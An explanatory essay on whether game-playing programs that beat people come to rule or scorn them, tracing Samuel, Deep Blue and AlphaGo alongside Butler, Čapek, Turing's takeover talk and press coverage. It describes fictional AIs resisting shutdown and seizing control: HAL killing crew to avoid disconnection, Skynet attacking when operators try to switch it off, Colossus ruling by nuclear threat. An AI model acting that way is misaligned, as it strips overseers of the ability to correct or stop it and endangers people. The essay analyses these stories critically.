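# Do machines that beat people come to rule or despise them? The rise-of-the-machines story and the record of game-playing systems

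## The question and its terms

In the rise-of-the-machines story, machines that surpass people turn on them, rule them or replace them. The story is older than the electronic computer, but game-playing programs have been its most public test. Over about half a century, these programs overtook the best human players of checkers, backgammon, chess and Go, often in front of an audience. What happened afterward to the programs and the people they beat is documented.

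One of the earliest such defeats came in 1962, when Robert Nealey, a blind checkers player from Stamford, Connecticut, conceded a game to an IBM computer. Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher who worked on machines that learn, had written the program and wanted a good game to print in the appendix of a paper. IBM's *Research News* introduced Nealey as a former state champion and one of the foremost players in the country. The game was a draw until his sixteenth move, when he moved the last man guarding his back row and gave the program a king and got nothing in return. He resigned eleven moves later.

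In a passage reprinted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer describes the public reaction as paranoia that "electronic monsters" were challenging mankind's intellectual superiority and might soon be smarter than people. Schaeffer was writing in 1997, thirty-five years after the game and with some sarcasm, so his account is weak evidence of what people thought in 1962. But it does capture the worry, which is about whether the winning machine will rule us and whether it looks down on us.

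### Domain superiority

A machine has domain superiority when it gets reliably better results than the best humans at one bounded task, such as chess. People feared the rise of the machines decades before machines had this superiority. Samuel's checkers program did not have it, although it beat Nealey in 1962. Nealey had won no major title by then (he won the Connecticut title four years later), and analysis by Schaeffer's checkers program, Chinook, showed that Samuel's program had blundered on its twenty-fifth move and that Nealey could still have drawn. Nealey won a six-game rematch by post, with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contestants for the world championship, Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, and lost all eight.

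The words "the best humans" matter as much as "reliably". In October 2015 AlphaGo, a Go program from Google's London AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. But Fan was not among the world's top 300 players, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*, and differences at the top of Go are very large. Lee Se-dol, who was near the top, studied those five games and expected to beat the program 5–0, or 4–1 on a bad day. Five months later he lost 4–1 to a much improved version.

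The remaining term is "one bounded task". Scientific American's *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse*, an opinion piece from the week of Lee's defeat, argues that machines will probably outdo people at any precisely specified task, and that they will do so because they are narrow. A hoe is better than a hand axe at digging up roots but worse at cutting wood. A robot arm builds cars better than a person on an assembly line but cannot change a diaper. On this view, a machine wins by leaving out whatever the task does not need, which would include most of what ruling anyone requires. The argument is good for special-purpose machines, but it does not apply to a machine that outdoes people at a great many tasks at once, since such a machine would not owe its results to narrowness.

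Chess players measure superiority with the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. Each player has a number, which rises when the player does better than expected and falls when the player does worse. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, the expected score of A in one game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Take a program at 3100 and a human at 2900, the approximate figures that Scientific American gave in 2016. The difference Rb − Ra is −200, and dividing by 400 gives −0.5. Ten to the power of −0.5 is about 0.316, so E = 1/1.316, or about 0.76.

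E is an average of points, and draws contribute to it, so the opinion piece is not quite right to describe this figure as the program winning roughly 76% of the time. Over a hundred games, 76 wins and 24 losses would give 0.76, but so would 52 wins and 48 draws. The difference matters at the top level, where draws are common and a clearly weaker player can lose only about half the time.

The gap has since grown. The strongest human, Magnus Carlsen, was rated 2804 on the December 2026 list of FIDE, the international chess federation. According to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026), that was his lowest rating since November 2010. Stockfish, a free chess engine developed by volunteers, is the strongest program that runs on ordinary processors. In November 2026 it had an estimated rating of 3650 on the main list of CCRL, a group that tests engines by playing them against one another. The difference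 is −846, so the exponent is −2.115, the power of ten is about 0.0077, and E is about 0.992. Carlsen could expect one draw in every 66 games or so, and no wins.

The 0.992 is best taken as "nearly every point", not as a measurement to three decimal places. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding a thousand points to every rating in a pool of players would not change any prediction. A rating therefore has meaning only among players who have met each other or have opponents in common. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives the same version of an engine, Stockfish 18, a rating of 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, both for variants of chess with a shuffled starting position. With Carlsen at 2804, the formula would predict that he scores one point in about 1,700 games against the higher rating and one in about 370 against the lower.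 Neither calculation would be worth much, because CCRL's engines play other engines and Carlsen plays people. The Swedish Chess Computer Association did tie its own engine ratings to human ones through games against people, but that was in 2000.

Handicap games avoid this problem because the human and the engine actually play each other. In August 2014 Nakamura, then fifth in the world, played four games against Stockfish 5, which played without its opening library or its tables of solved endgames. He had the help of an older engine in two games, and the white pieces and an extra pawn in the other two. Stockfish won each pair of games by 1½ to ½. Four games are few, but the handicap was heavy and the engine was much weaker than its successors. In 2020 the Stockfish developers estimated that version 11, on a four-core processor, could hold its own against the human champion with a thousandth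 of the thinking time, or about seven seconds to the champion's two hours. That estimate did not come from a match. The developers have since improved the program, and they put the current version, 19, up to 44 points above version 18.

### The contests

Seven contests come up often in discussions of machines that beat people. They involve Samuel's program, Chinook, AlphaGo, Hans Berliner's backgammon program BKG 9.8, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, and IBM's Watson, which answered questions on the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*.

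| Program and year | Game | Human | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel's program, 1962 | Checkers | Robert Nealey | Program won one game |
| BKG 9.8, 1979 | Backgammon | Luigi Villa | Program won 7–1 |
| Chinook, 1994 | Checkers | Marion Tinsley | Six draws, then Tinsley withdrew through illness |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Chess | Garry Kasparov | Program won 3½–2½ |
| Watson, 2011 | *Jeopardy!* | Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter | Program won |
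| AlphaGo, 2016 | Go | Lee Se-dol | Program won 4–1 |
| AlphaGo, 2017 | Go | Ke Jie | Program won 3–0 |

Winning a match does not by itself establish domain superiority. Kasparov had beaten Deep Blue in 1996 with three wins, two draws and a loss, so he was ahead 6½ to 5½ over the twelve games of both matches, although IBM had strengthened the machine in between. By the Elo formula, Deep Blue's 3½ points out of six in 1997 correspond to a lead of about 58 rating points, and six games are too few to establish even that. AlphaGo's four wins out of five correspond to about 240 points, which is more convincing but still rests on five games. In chess, the case for superiority rests much less on the famous 1997 match than on the games engines have played since, mostly without an audience.

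### Domination, displacement, contempt and indifference

If the machine's superiority is real, four further things might be true of the machine or of the people it has beaten, and people tend to confuse them in everyday speech.

Domination is the power to decide what happens to people against their will. A landlord who can evict a tenant at a week's notice has it, even if he likes the tenant and wants only the rent. He doesn't have to want power for its own sake or be better than the tenant at anything.

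Displacement is the loss of a role, income or standing because a machine does the task better. Telephone operators lost their work to switching equipment that connected calls faster than they could. The telephone companies decided to replace them, and the equipment had no intentions of its own. Employers usually make this decision.

Contempt is an attitude that ranks another as inferior and unworthy of regard, like that of a diner who snaps his fingers at a waiter and never looks at his face. Contempt and domination can each occur without the other. The diner may have very little power over the waiter, and a landlord may think highly of a tenant he has power over. A machine's wording is poor evidence of contempt. A photograph in John Pfeiffer's *The Thinking Machine* (1962) shows Samuel beside a computer that, according to the caption, is about to win at checkers and type out "Sorry, you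 lose." A reader can find sympathy or gloating in that line, but somebody at IBM presumably wrote it in advance. Crediting the computer with either feeling is anthropomorphism, the ascription of human feelings or motives to something that may not have them. What a system would need in order to feel contempt is a separate question.

Indifference is the absence of any attitude to people, favourable or hostile. Rain that spoils a wedding is indifferent to the couple. People also use the word for a mild form of contempt, as when they complain of an official's indifference, but an official who has noticed someone and decided that they do not matter has an attitude to them. An indifferent machine could still be dangerous, because if it had power over people it would dominate them without scorning them.

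A pocket calculator helps to keep these apart. It is better than people at arithmetic, and larger machines are much further ahead. Scientific American estimated in 2016 that computers could multiply 858 trillion pairs of eight-digit numbers in the time the best human needed for ten. Yet a calculator has no power over anyone and no opinion of anyone, and it is indifferent only in the sense that a stone is. The one serious charge that does apply is displacement, because calculating machines took over the work of clerks who did calculations for a living under the job title "computer".

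Games may invite the rise-of-the-machines story because they have an opponent. When a person loses to a machine, it is natural to ask what the machine has in mind. Nobody tells this story about calculators or diving equipment, or sees them as rivals, although the gap between what people can do with and without them is just as wide. People have swum down 331 feet unaided and 702 feet with fins, weights and inflatable bags, and have travelled to the deepest part of the sea in machines.

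### Three claims in one story

People who tell the rise-of-the-machines story about a lost match usually run together three claims:

1. Winners rule: a machine that surpasses people will come to have power over them against their will.

2. Winners scorn: a machine that surpasses people will regard them as inferior and unworthy.

3. The beaten lose their place: people whom a machine surpasses will lose their role, their income or their standing.

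Each claim needs its own evidence. To test the claim that winners rule, one can look at what the programs controlled beyond the board after they had won. That record can show whether superiority at chess is enough to bring power over people, but not what superiority at persuasion, planning or weapons design would bring. The claim therefore also needs an argument, independent of the chess results, about how skill turns into power.

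A program's margin of victory doesn't show whether it despises the people it beats. A program that wins every game by the largest possible score is strong, but it could have contempt for its opponents, respect them or have no attitudes at all. The evidence would have to concern what goes on in the system and whether any of it amounts to an attitude. Nealey had played Samuel's program more than anyone outside IBM. After the rematch he praised the beauty of its mathematics and said that its "complete lack of imagination" was its greatest strength, but he did not describe it as haughty.

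Of these questions, it is easiest to check whether the people who are beaten lose their place, because we can count jobs, prize money and players. But being worse than a machine is different from being replaced by one. The human computing clerks were both outperformed and replaced. On the figures above, Carlsen could hope for a draw with Stockfish only every few months if they played daily, yet he is still number one in the world rankings, which exclude engines.

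## How machine rule was pictured from Samuel Butler to The Terminator

In 1863, when no machine could play checkers, Samuel Butler imagined machines ruling people. He was farming sheep in New Zealand, and Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* less than four years earlier. In a letter to *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, Butler applied Darwin's theory to tools.

### Butler's machines and Čapek's robots

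In *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler treats the lever, the wedge and the pulley as the earliest forms of "mechanical life" and later machines as their descendants. People take the place of natural selection by keeping and improving the machines that serve them best. With each improvement, they depend on machines more and spend more time tending them. Butler expects that people will eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thinks the machines will treat people well because they will need people to feed them, repair them and build the next generation.

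Butler's machines have no wish to rule, and he describes them as free of jealousy, greed and every other evil passion. They prevail without a battle because people cannot do without them. The only call to violence in the letter is Butler's own demand, at the end, that every machine be destroyed. He adds that if people find this impossible, their servitude has already begun.

Butler was at least half joking, but he kept the idea. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), the narrator finds a country whose people followed this advice and destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years. Other writers had similar thoughts. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of the idea of self-reproducing machines, counts at least three authors who, in the twenty years after 1860, wrote at length about such machines and what they would mean for humanity.

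Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) replaced this slow takeover with a revolt. It also introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, forced labour. In the play, a factory makes artificial workers from a substance like living flesh and sells them in large numbers, first as labourers and later as soldiers. People stop working and then stop having children. Helena, a visitor who pities the robots, persuades a factory scientist to make some of them more like people. The robots rise up and kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands, as they do.

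Radius, one of the leaders of Čapek's robots, announces that he wants no master and wants to be master over people. In their leaflet, the rebels declare that robots are stronger and more intelligent than man, whom they call a parasite living off them. They use their superiority to justify both ruling people and despising them. They win the war because their owners have mass-produced them, armed them and given up doing anything for themselves, not through superiority alone. The robots gain little from victory, since Helena has burned the formula they need to make more of their kind.

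### The electronic brain

On 14 February 1946 the US Army and the University of Pennsylvania showed reporters ENIAC, a thirty-ton electronic calculator that the university's engineers had designed to compute artillery tables. In the demonstration, which Martin (1995) describes in *ENIAC*, the mathematician Arthur Burks had the machine add 5,000 numbers in one second. It then took twenty seconds to calculate the path of a shell that needed thirty seconds to reach its target. A person with a desk calculator needed about three days for the same calculation.

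The next day's *Philadelphia Evening Bulletin* announced that the machine "Thinks Faster than Einstein". Other papers called it a magic brain or a robot brain, and the *New York Post* joked that the machine would not look after the baby yet. The *Los Alamos Times* called it a "mathematical Frankenstein" as praise for its speed and accuracy. Later accounts, such as Ghosts of DC's *Washington’s First AI Panic Happened in 1950*, say the headlines also called it a "giant brain". None of the headlines Martin reprints uses that phrase, though a couple of reports called ENIAC a "mental giant".

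In this coverage, ENIAC had no desires and threatened nobody. The headline writers were impressed that it could do a hundred years of mathematics in two hours, or the work of 20,000 people. Readers had reason to fear for jobs and for human pride, but the papers gave them no reason to fear a revolt.

Martin argues that the headlines shaped opinion for decades. She points to surveys from 1963, 1971, 1981 and 1991 in which a significant number of people still agreed, for example, that computers can think as a human being thinks. The surveys are good evidence that the image lasted, but much weaker evidence that the headlines caused it. They have no baseline from before 1946, and by 1963 people had also seen computers in films, advertisements and television. The articles she studied also come from papers collected for a lawsuit, and she analysed mainly the headlines.

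She also portrays the scientists as sober people trying to correct an excitable press. *Imagining the thinking machine*, a study of about a hundred articles each from *Scientific American* and *New Scientist* between 1950 and 1975, directly challenges this view. It finds that AI researchers helped build the myth by comparing computers to brains and treating present failures as future achievements. The mathematician John Kemeny, for instance, told readers that a normal human being is like a universal machine, able to learn anything given enough time.

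Edmund Berkeley, a former insurance executive, wrote the first popular book about computers, *Giant brains; or, Machines that think* (1949), and he meant the title literally. According to *Conjoined Twins*, a history of how AI and computer science grew up together, he counted any machine as a mechanical brain if it could handle information, move it from one part of itself to another and flexibly control the order of its operations. Berkeley gave readers instructions for building one at home from two light bulbs, some relays and two paper-tape readers. He expected the large machines to match the human brain quickly and eventually to outstrip it. In his last chapter he asks how society may control machines that think, so he saw control as a problem that people would have to solve, even though his definition of thinking involves no will.

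John Kobler's *You're Not Very Smart After All* brought the fears to a mass magazine, the Saturday Evening Post, in February 1950. It introduced computers as "electronic monsters" and contrasted the views of two professors. Howard Aiken of Harvard, who had built several of the machines, said they could think no more than a stone could. Norbert Wiener of MIT, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), thought they closely resembled human brains and could even have nervous breakdowns, when an electrical impulse circulated out of control.

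Yet Wiener feared that greedy individuals or totalitarian governments would use the machines they owned to rig markets and curtail liberty. He did not expect the machines to seize power themselves. He also feared that computers would devalue mental work as the steam shovel had devalued manual labour, and that because they were cheaper, people of average ability or less would have nothing left to sell that anyone would pay for.

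The word "monster" suited the computer both for its size and because a machine with a memory, a brain and a pet name straddled the line between person and thing. The philosopher Noël Carroll argues that the monsters of horror fiction disturb people because they straddle two categories, as Frankenstein's creature is both living and dead. Broadcasters in 1950s America exploited this effect and also tried to soften it. When Edward R. Murrow presented the navy's Whirlwind computer on television in 1951, he confessed to "considerable trepidation" about interviewing it. CBS used UNIVAC, an early commercial computer, for the 1952 presidential election, and the network's news director, Sig Mickelson, later recalled that CBS had decided to humanise the machine to reassure viewers. The presenter joked with a teletype in the studio, while the computer itself was in Philadelphia.

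That night also showed that a machine could be correct and still have little power. Early in the count, UNIVAC predicted that Eisenhower would win 438 electoral votes, and he won 442. According to Ghosts of DC, its operators did not believe the prediction because surveys had indicated an uncertain race, so they softened it before it went on air.

### "Only what it's told"

Computer makers objected to this talk of brains from the beginning. Martin reports that on the day after the demonstration the War Department was already cautioning that ENIAC did not replace creative human thinking. John Mauchly, its co-inventor, told the *Baltimore Sun* that it would free scientists from drudgery. In November 1946 the British physicist Douglas Hartree wrote to *The Times* of London to object to the term "electronic brain", arguing that such machines could do only exactly what people told them to do. Kobler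 repeated the point in *The Saturday Evening Post*, adding that a computer given nonsensical orders would produce nonsensical answers. Thomas J. Watson, the president of IBM, assured his readers that no machine could take the place of the scientist. But the men who ran IBM's machine told Kobler that it had a temperament, and they patted it when it worked well and scolded it when it faltered.

During the 1950s the reassurance became more organised. According to Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains*, research by Charles Yood shows that the business-machine industry launched a full-scale public relations campaign, including testimony before Congress, to deny that computers destroyed jobs. In 2000 Yood, then a doctoral student in history, found boxes of cartoons, magazine articles and press releases in IBM's archives that reflected the public's fear of computers. That fear came partly from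 the sales pitch, because consultants had been telling executives that the machines would surpass people at a whole range of office tasks, which gave clerks reason to fear for their jobs.

A 1961 study by the Bureau of Labor Statistics appeared to vindicate the industry. It found that twenty companies that had installed a large computer had laid off nine of the 2,800 employees affected. Yood considers the figure a little misleading because jobs could disappear without layoffs. Some companies moved people to other departments and relied on women leaving when they married or became pregnant.

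IBM is also said to have played down its research on artificial intelligence around 1960 so as not to frighten customers, and to have had its salesmen repeat that computers do only what they are told. The evidence for this is thinner than the evidence for the campaign about jobs. Yood's findings, as Penn State presents them, concern office automation, not IBM's research policy. Watson was already offering his reassurance in 1950, and *Conjoined Twins* notes that the term "artificial intelligence" first appeared five years later. IBM also publicized its best-known learning program. Its *Research News* celebrated the checkers game against Nealey in 1962, and two years later Arthur Samuel, by then a consultant to IBM's director of research, discussed the program with *Fortune*. IBM may still have cut or renamed other projects, but on this evidence it is safer to say that the company presented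 its AI work as harmless than that it kept quiet about it.

The argument that a computer does only what it is told addresses just one of the fears, that a computer might rebel. An employer can still tell an obedient computer to do a clerk's job, and a dictatorship can still use one against its citizens. Obedience doesn't limit skill either. Arthur Samuel's checkers program followed the instructions he wrote, including instructions for learning from its games, and came to beat him consistently.

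### Turing's machines that take control

In a lecture in February 1947, the British mathematician Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936, granted that computers had so far done only what people instructed them to do. This was because their builders meant to use them as slaves, on jobs that the user understood completely. He asked whether people always had to use them that way. He had in mind a machine that could learn, and whose teacher would not know in detail what was going on inside it.

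In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*, Turing (1951) argued that engineers could build a machine that learned from experience and that a teacher could educate much like a child. He then asked his listeners to assume that such machines were possible and to consider the consequences. Once machine thinking had started, he said, it would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers". The machines would not die, so they would keep what they had learned, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. People should therefore expect them at some stage "to take control", as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

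Turing does not ascribe hatred, grievance or even ambition to these machines. Like Butler's, they end up in charge because of what they can do. He does not explain how greater intelligence would lead to control. That step needs an argument, since UNIVAC's operators easily overruled a machine whose answer was better than theirs. His reference to *Erewhon* suggests that he pictured people growing dependent on machines rather than an uprising.

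In another BBC talk that year, Turing said that even if people kept control of the machines, say by cutting the electricity whenever it mattered, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He compared this humiliation to being overtaken by the pig or the rat, and said that the danger from machines, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

Readers still disagree about how seriously Turing meant this. Jack Copeland, who edited his papers, dismissed the vision of machines in control as comic-strip stuff. Others read it as gentle mockery of people who panic about machines, or as satire on intellectuals. Turing did tease intellectuals in the radio talk. He expected them to oppose thinking machines for fear of losing their jobs, and told them not to worry because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. But he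 had been making the underlying argument in earnest for four years, since 1947, so he was probably not only joking.

### Three fears in 1964

By the 1960s these fears were familiar enough for a business magazine to list them. Burck (1964) named three in a long *Fortune* article, *Will the computer outwit man?*: that computers would cause intolerable unemployment, that they would become so intelligent that they would push most people into a "humiliating and intolerably inferior role", and that people would surrender important decisions to them, including moral and social ones.

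In the terms of the previous section, unemployment is displacement, the inferior role is a loss of standing, and the surrender of decisions is abdication. People can feel a loss of standing whether or not the machine has any view of them. Abdication can end in something very like domination, because people who have handed over a decision may be unable to take it back. None of this requires a revolt. Employers cause unemployment by buying computers that work as intended, and managers give a computer power when they stop questioning its output.

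Burck spent least time on unemployment, which he thought economic growth would take care of. On whether people would be reduced to an inferior role, he relied largely on Samuel. Samuel told him that the checkers program beat its author through infallible memory, accuracy and speed, not because it knew anything a person could not know. Samuel scoffed at the idea that a machine would acquire a will of its own, a point on which he had already clashed with Wiener. He thought machines would one day program and even design other machines, but only after people had shown them how, so people would stay in charge. He allowed one exception, an artificial brain as complex as the human one, but thought building it was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Others Burck consulted were bolder. Marvin Minsky of MIT predicted that in thirty years computers would in many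 ways be smarter than people.

The idea that people would hand their decisions over to machines got the most careful treatment. Burck summarised an article in *Science* by David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, who worried that a computer's neat and unhesitating answers would tempt people to skip value judgments. In their example, a computer plots the cheapest route for a new highway from physical measurements, and people may not notice that the calculation left out whether the road would be ugly. They also feared that military systems would react so fast that the people nominally in charge would have no time to decide.

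The psychologist Ulric Neisser explained to Burck why this was dangerous. If machines thought as people do, he said, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people. But a computer pursues only the problem it is working on, while a person acts from many motives at once and is supposed to do the right thing even when something unexpected happens. The machine Neisser described is dangerous because it has too few motives, almost the reverse of Čapek's robots, which become dangerous once they are more like people.

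Burck called these warnings one-sided, though he granted that they contained a valid point. His main answer was that most computers belonged to businesses, and that a company that left its decisions to a machine would lose to smarter competitors. That holds as long as the machine decides badly. If its decisions are as good as a manager's, or slightly worse but much cheaper, competition rewards the company that defers to it. Burck partly saw this, remarking that the fear of abdication would be academic if computers ever surpassed human judgment.

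### HAL, Colossus and Skynet

Early films about computers were mostly comedies and crime stories. In *Desk Set* (1957), a computer arrives in a television network's research department and dismisses the whole staff, the head of the network and the engineer who installed it, who is not on the payroll. *The Electronic B.R.A.I.N*, an essay on computers in film and television, finds that the plots of the 1960s and 1970s mostly involved computers in gambling, greed, seduction and crime. In *The Honeymoon Machine* (1961), for example, sailors use a missile computer to predict roulette.

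The best-known portrayals of machine rule come from three films released between 1968 and 1984. The table compares the machines' motives and the sources of their power.

| Machine and film | Assigned task | Why it turns on people | Source of its power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAL 9000, *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | Run a spaceship | Conflicting orders, then the crew's plan to disconnect it | Control of the ship and its life support | An astronaut disconnects it |
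| Colossus, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | Prevent war | People resist the terms on which it keeps the peace | Nuclear missiles | It stays in control |
| Skynet, *The Terminator* (1984) | Run American defences | Self-defence: it regards all people as a threat | Nuclear missiles, then armed machines | People defeat it after a long war |

HAL's motive is clearest in the novel Arthur C. Clarke wrote alongside the film. HAL was built to report the truth, but the mission's planners ordered it to hide the purpose of the voyage from the two astronauts who were awake. Under this strain it begins to make mistakes. When it learns that the astronauts mean to disconnect it, it kills one of them, along with three colleagues in hibernation. Earlier in the film, HAL beats the same astronaut at chess and thanks him for an enjoyable game. Its victory is unrelated to the murders, which it can commit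 because it runs the ship.

Colossus's orders do not conflict. The American president gives it sole command of the nuclear arsenal and seals it inside a mountain to prevent tampering. It discovers a Soviet counterpart, insists on a link between them, and fires missiles when the two governments cut the connection. It then keeps the peace by threatening to kill anyone who disobeys. It does what its makers asked, by means they failed to rule out. Of the three, it comes closest to pure domination, but it also promises to end famine and disease.

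Skynet, whose name has become shorthand for murderous AI, acts to survive, and nothing it does requires hatred of people. In The Terminator (1984), a soldier from the future explains that the defence network came to see all people as a threat, not just those on the other side. The 1991 sequel adds that when Skynet became self-aware, its operators panicked and tried to switch it off, and it launched its missiles at Russia knowing that the Russian counterattack would destroy its enemies at home.

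All three machines have power because people gave them control of a ship or an arsenal before the trouble began. The films start with the abdication Burck described and add violence, which he left out. They also add a moment when the machine turns on people. Butler, who described a slow growth of dependence, has no such moment. A film can show an astronaut struggling with an airlock far more easily than it can show a society forgetting how to manage without its tools.

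Films also made machines talk to people, because they needed an antagonist who could answer back. Butler's machines are silent, and Turing's talk mainly to one another. *The Electronic B.R.A.I.N* notes that the fictional computers of this period often spoke to people in an imperious, condescending or sarcastic way. Colossus tells its creator that under its rule he will lose only the emotion of pride. Lines like these, and fiction in which scorn is the machine's whole character, probably did more than any theory to make people associate superior machines with contempt.

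### Other traditions

Machine revolt is less central in some traditions outside Europe and America. In the *Liezi*, an old Chinese Daoist collection, a craftsman presents King Mu with an artificial man that sings, dances and then winks at the king's concubines. The king, furious at this breach of manners, wants to execute the craftsman, who saves himself by taking the figure apart to show that it is only leather, wood and glue. The king then admires the workmanship, and he never fears that the machine will rule him.

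Japan's most popular fictional robots are helpers. Astro Boy, whom Osamu Tezuka created in 1952, protects people who often treat robots badly. Doraemon, a robot cat who first appeared in 1969, comes back from the future to help a struggling schoolboy, whereas Skynet sends the Terminator back to kill the mother of its enemy before he is born. Commentators often trace this friendliness to Shinto and Buddhist ideas that objects may have spirits, an explanation that is possible but hard to test. The difference from Western stories is one of emphasis, because the darker story exists in Japan too. In one volume of Tezuka's *Phoenix*, from the late 1960s, people have let computers govern their cities. Two of the computers disagree, neither will give way, and they order a war that wipes out nearly everyone.

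## How the press and the sponsors told the matches

In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL starts work in January 1997. In May 1997, Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played six games in Manhattan against IBM's Deep Blue, and *Newsweek* ran a cover story called "The Brain's Last Stand". When he lost, the *New York Times* reported that an IBM machine had beaten "Humanity's Champ", and *The Guardian* called the result a giant step for "computerkind".

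A chess match concerns only its two sides, but in 1997 many journalists presented one as a contest between humanity and machines. To do so, they let a single player represent the whole species, left out the engineers and treated the score as a forecast. The companies that staged the later matches kept parts of this story and dropped others.

### One man for the species

IBM staged the match for an audience. *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007) describes the playing room as a set built for television to look like a professor's study, with bookshelves, wing-backed chairs and a model sailboat. A Russian flag and an American flag stood on the table. The computer was in a locked room down the hall. CNN broadcast hourly updates.

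Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) report in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that IBM's press room held 90 people, but more than 300 journalists eventually had accreditation, and the press moved to half of the building's top floor. Up to 500 spectators, most of whom had paid $25, followed each game on screens in an auditorium downstairs, and five of the six games sold out. The crowd favored Kasparov. It greeted the IBM team with cheers and boos after the fifth game and gave Kasparov a standing ovation after the sixth, which he lost.

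Kasparov had helped to create his own role in the story. In 1989, after beating one of Deep Blue's predecessors, he said that a computer able to beat the world champion would also be able to read the best books and write the best plays, which he thought impossible. Before the 1997 match he told *USA Today* that "brain superiority is something that keeps us in charge of the planet." He added that if chess put that superiority in doubt, no one knew what would happen. This is the claim that winners rule, with humans as the current winners. Kasparov offered no argument for it, and the newspapers that quoted him hardly needed one, because readers knew the story from films.

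Kasparov was an odd choice to represent mankind. Almost everybody alive would have lost to him, and most chess players had for years been losing to programs they had bought in a shop, without anybody taking those losses as defeats for mankind. But a champion can stand for everyone as long as he is the last person still winning. *The Times* of London had already treated his defeat as everyone's in 1994, when he lost a fast game to a program that cost less than £150. Its writer asked what it meant for the rest of the herd if a few chips could surpass one of the race's intellectual champions.

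The role may even have affected how the champions played. Kasparov and his successor, Vladimir Kramnik, later managed only draws in matches against programs that most commentators thought inferior. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, suspected that the pressure not to lose to a computer had overwhelmed them. This is a guess, but a generous one, since Hsu's own machine had beaten Kasparov.

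### The people behind the machine

In the 1996 and 1997 matches, Kasparov sat opposite an IBM scientist, who typed Kasparov's moves into a terminal and moved the pieces for Deep Blue. Bloomfield and Vurdubakis (2008) point out in *IBM's Chess Players* that many of the published pictures cropped the scientist out. Their article is about how the press came to present the matches as a conflict between "human" and "machine", and what that account omitted.

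The press and the sponsors left out a good deal. The rules let the operator offer a draw, accept one or resign, with or without consulting the program. In the fifth game of 1996 the operator turned down Kasparov's offer of a draw "in the interests of science", and Deep Blue lost. IBM's team adjusted the program between games. Nick de Firmian, one of the grandmasters IBM hired, chose the opening moves for both of the 1997 wins and later wrote that they had put Kasparov in a bad position before the computer began to "think". Kasparov also had advisers, and he kept three computers in his hotel suite. He resigned the second game of 1997 in a position he could have drawn. Bloomfield and Vurdubakis link this to his faith in the machine's calculations, which led him to assume that it had already looked at everything.

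They conclude that the intelligence on show depended on the machine's operators and was not a property inside the machine. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued the opposite after the 1996 match. He wrote that we may congratulate IBM's engineers, just as we may congratulate Kasparov's teachers, but that Kasparov, not his teachers, beat Deep Blue.

Dennett is more convincing about who deserves the credit. Resigning and agreeing to draws are decisions about when to stop, and the operators did not find the winning moves in the middle of the game. Today's engines play far better than Deep Blue did, without human operators. Bloomfield and Vurdubakis make a stronger case about the press. Readers who saw only a man and a machine could not know that one group of people with computers was playing another.

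With the engineers gone, journalists had to find another explanation for the machine's behaviour, and some chose a psychological one. When Deep Blue crashed during a game in 1996, *The Guardian*'s chess correspondent, probably joking, diagnosed stress brought on by Kasparov's cautious play. Others called the machine a monster. Bloomfield and Vurdubakis argue that the word was used because the machine is a tool that appears to act for itself. Noël Carroll would explain it in much the same way, but they take the idea from the anthropologist Mary Douglas. They judge the coverage more anxious than celebratory, based on reading and quoting articles, many of them British, rather than counting them.

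### From a result to a forecast

The columnist Charles Krauthammer was both gloomy and celebratory in his *Time* article on the 1996 match, but a year later he was simply frightened. In the Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997), he sets aside the last game, which Kasparov lost through a slip in the opening, and bases his forecast on the second. Kasparov had steered that game into a blocked position with little to calculate, because computers were supposed to be helpless in such positions. Deep Blue slowly squeezed him and won. Grandmasters said they would have mistaken its play for a great human player's.

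Krauthammer argues from this that Deep Blue had passed the Turing test, though only for chess. Its programmers had not been trying to imitate human thought, so, he reasons, its humanlike play came from the sheer quantity of calculation. Human intelligence and self-awareness also came from quantity, as brains grew larger and more complex, and he sees no reason in principle why silicon should be different. He allows decades for a more general machine intelligence and perhaps a few centuries for machines with a will of their own. He agrees with sceptics that such machines would feel nothing, and he thinks beings that surpass us in logic and have no feelings at all are the most terrifying kind.

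Krauthammer's point was that Deep Blue's play looked human even though it came from calculation, so the usual answer at the time, that the machine only calculated, doesn't refute him. Schaeffer and Plaat describe the calculation behind the bishop move that most impressed Kasparov in the second game. The program spent about fifteen minutes on it instead of the usual three, calculated that the more obvious queen move would give Kasparov too much in return, and switched. A better objection to Krauthammer is that nobody had run the test. The grandmasters knew which side was the computer, and we can only guess what they would have thought otherwise. One move that looked human was also apparently a mistake. According to Distillations, a magazine of the history of science, the engineer Murray Campbell revealed long afterwards that a puzzling sacrifice, in which Kasparov had seen a spark of human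 intelligence, was a glitch.

Campbell had told reporters that one could never know for sure why the machine had chosen a particular move. Krauthammer infers from this that it will grow beyond our control, which is the weakest step in his argument. Not understanding a machine may make it harder to control, but in 1997 the people who could not explain the move could still change the program overnight, resign on the machine's behalf and, after the match, take it apart.

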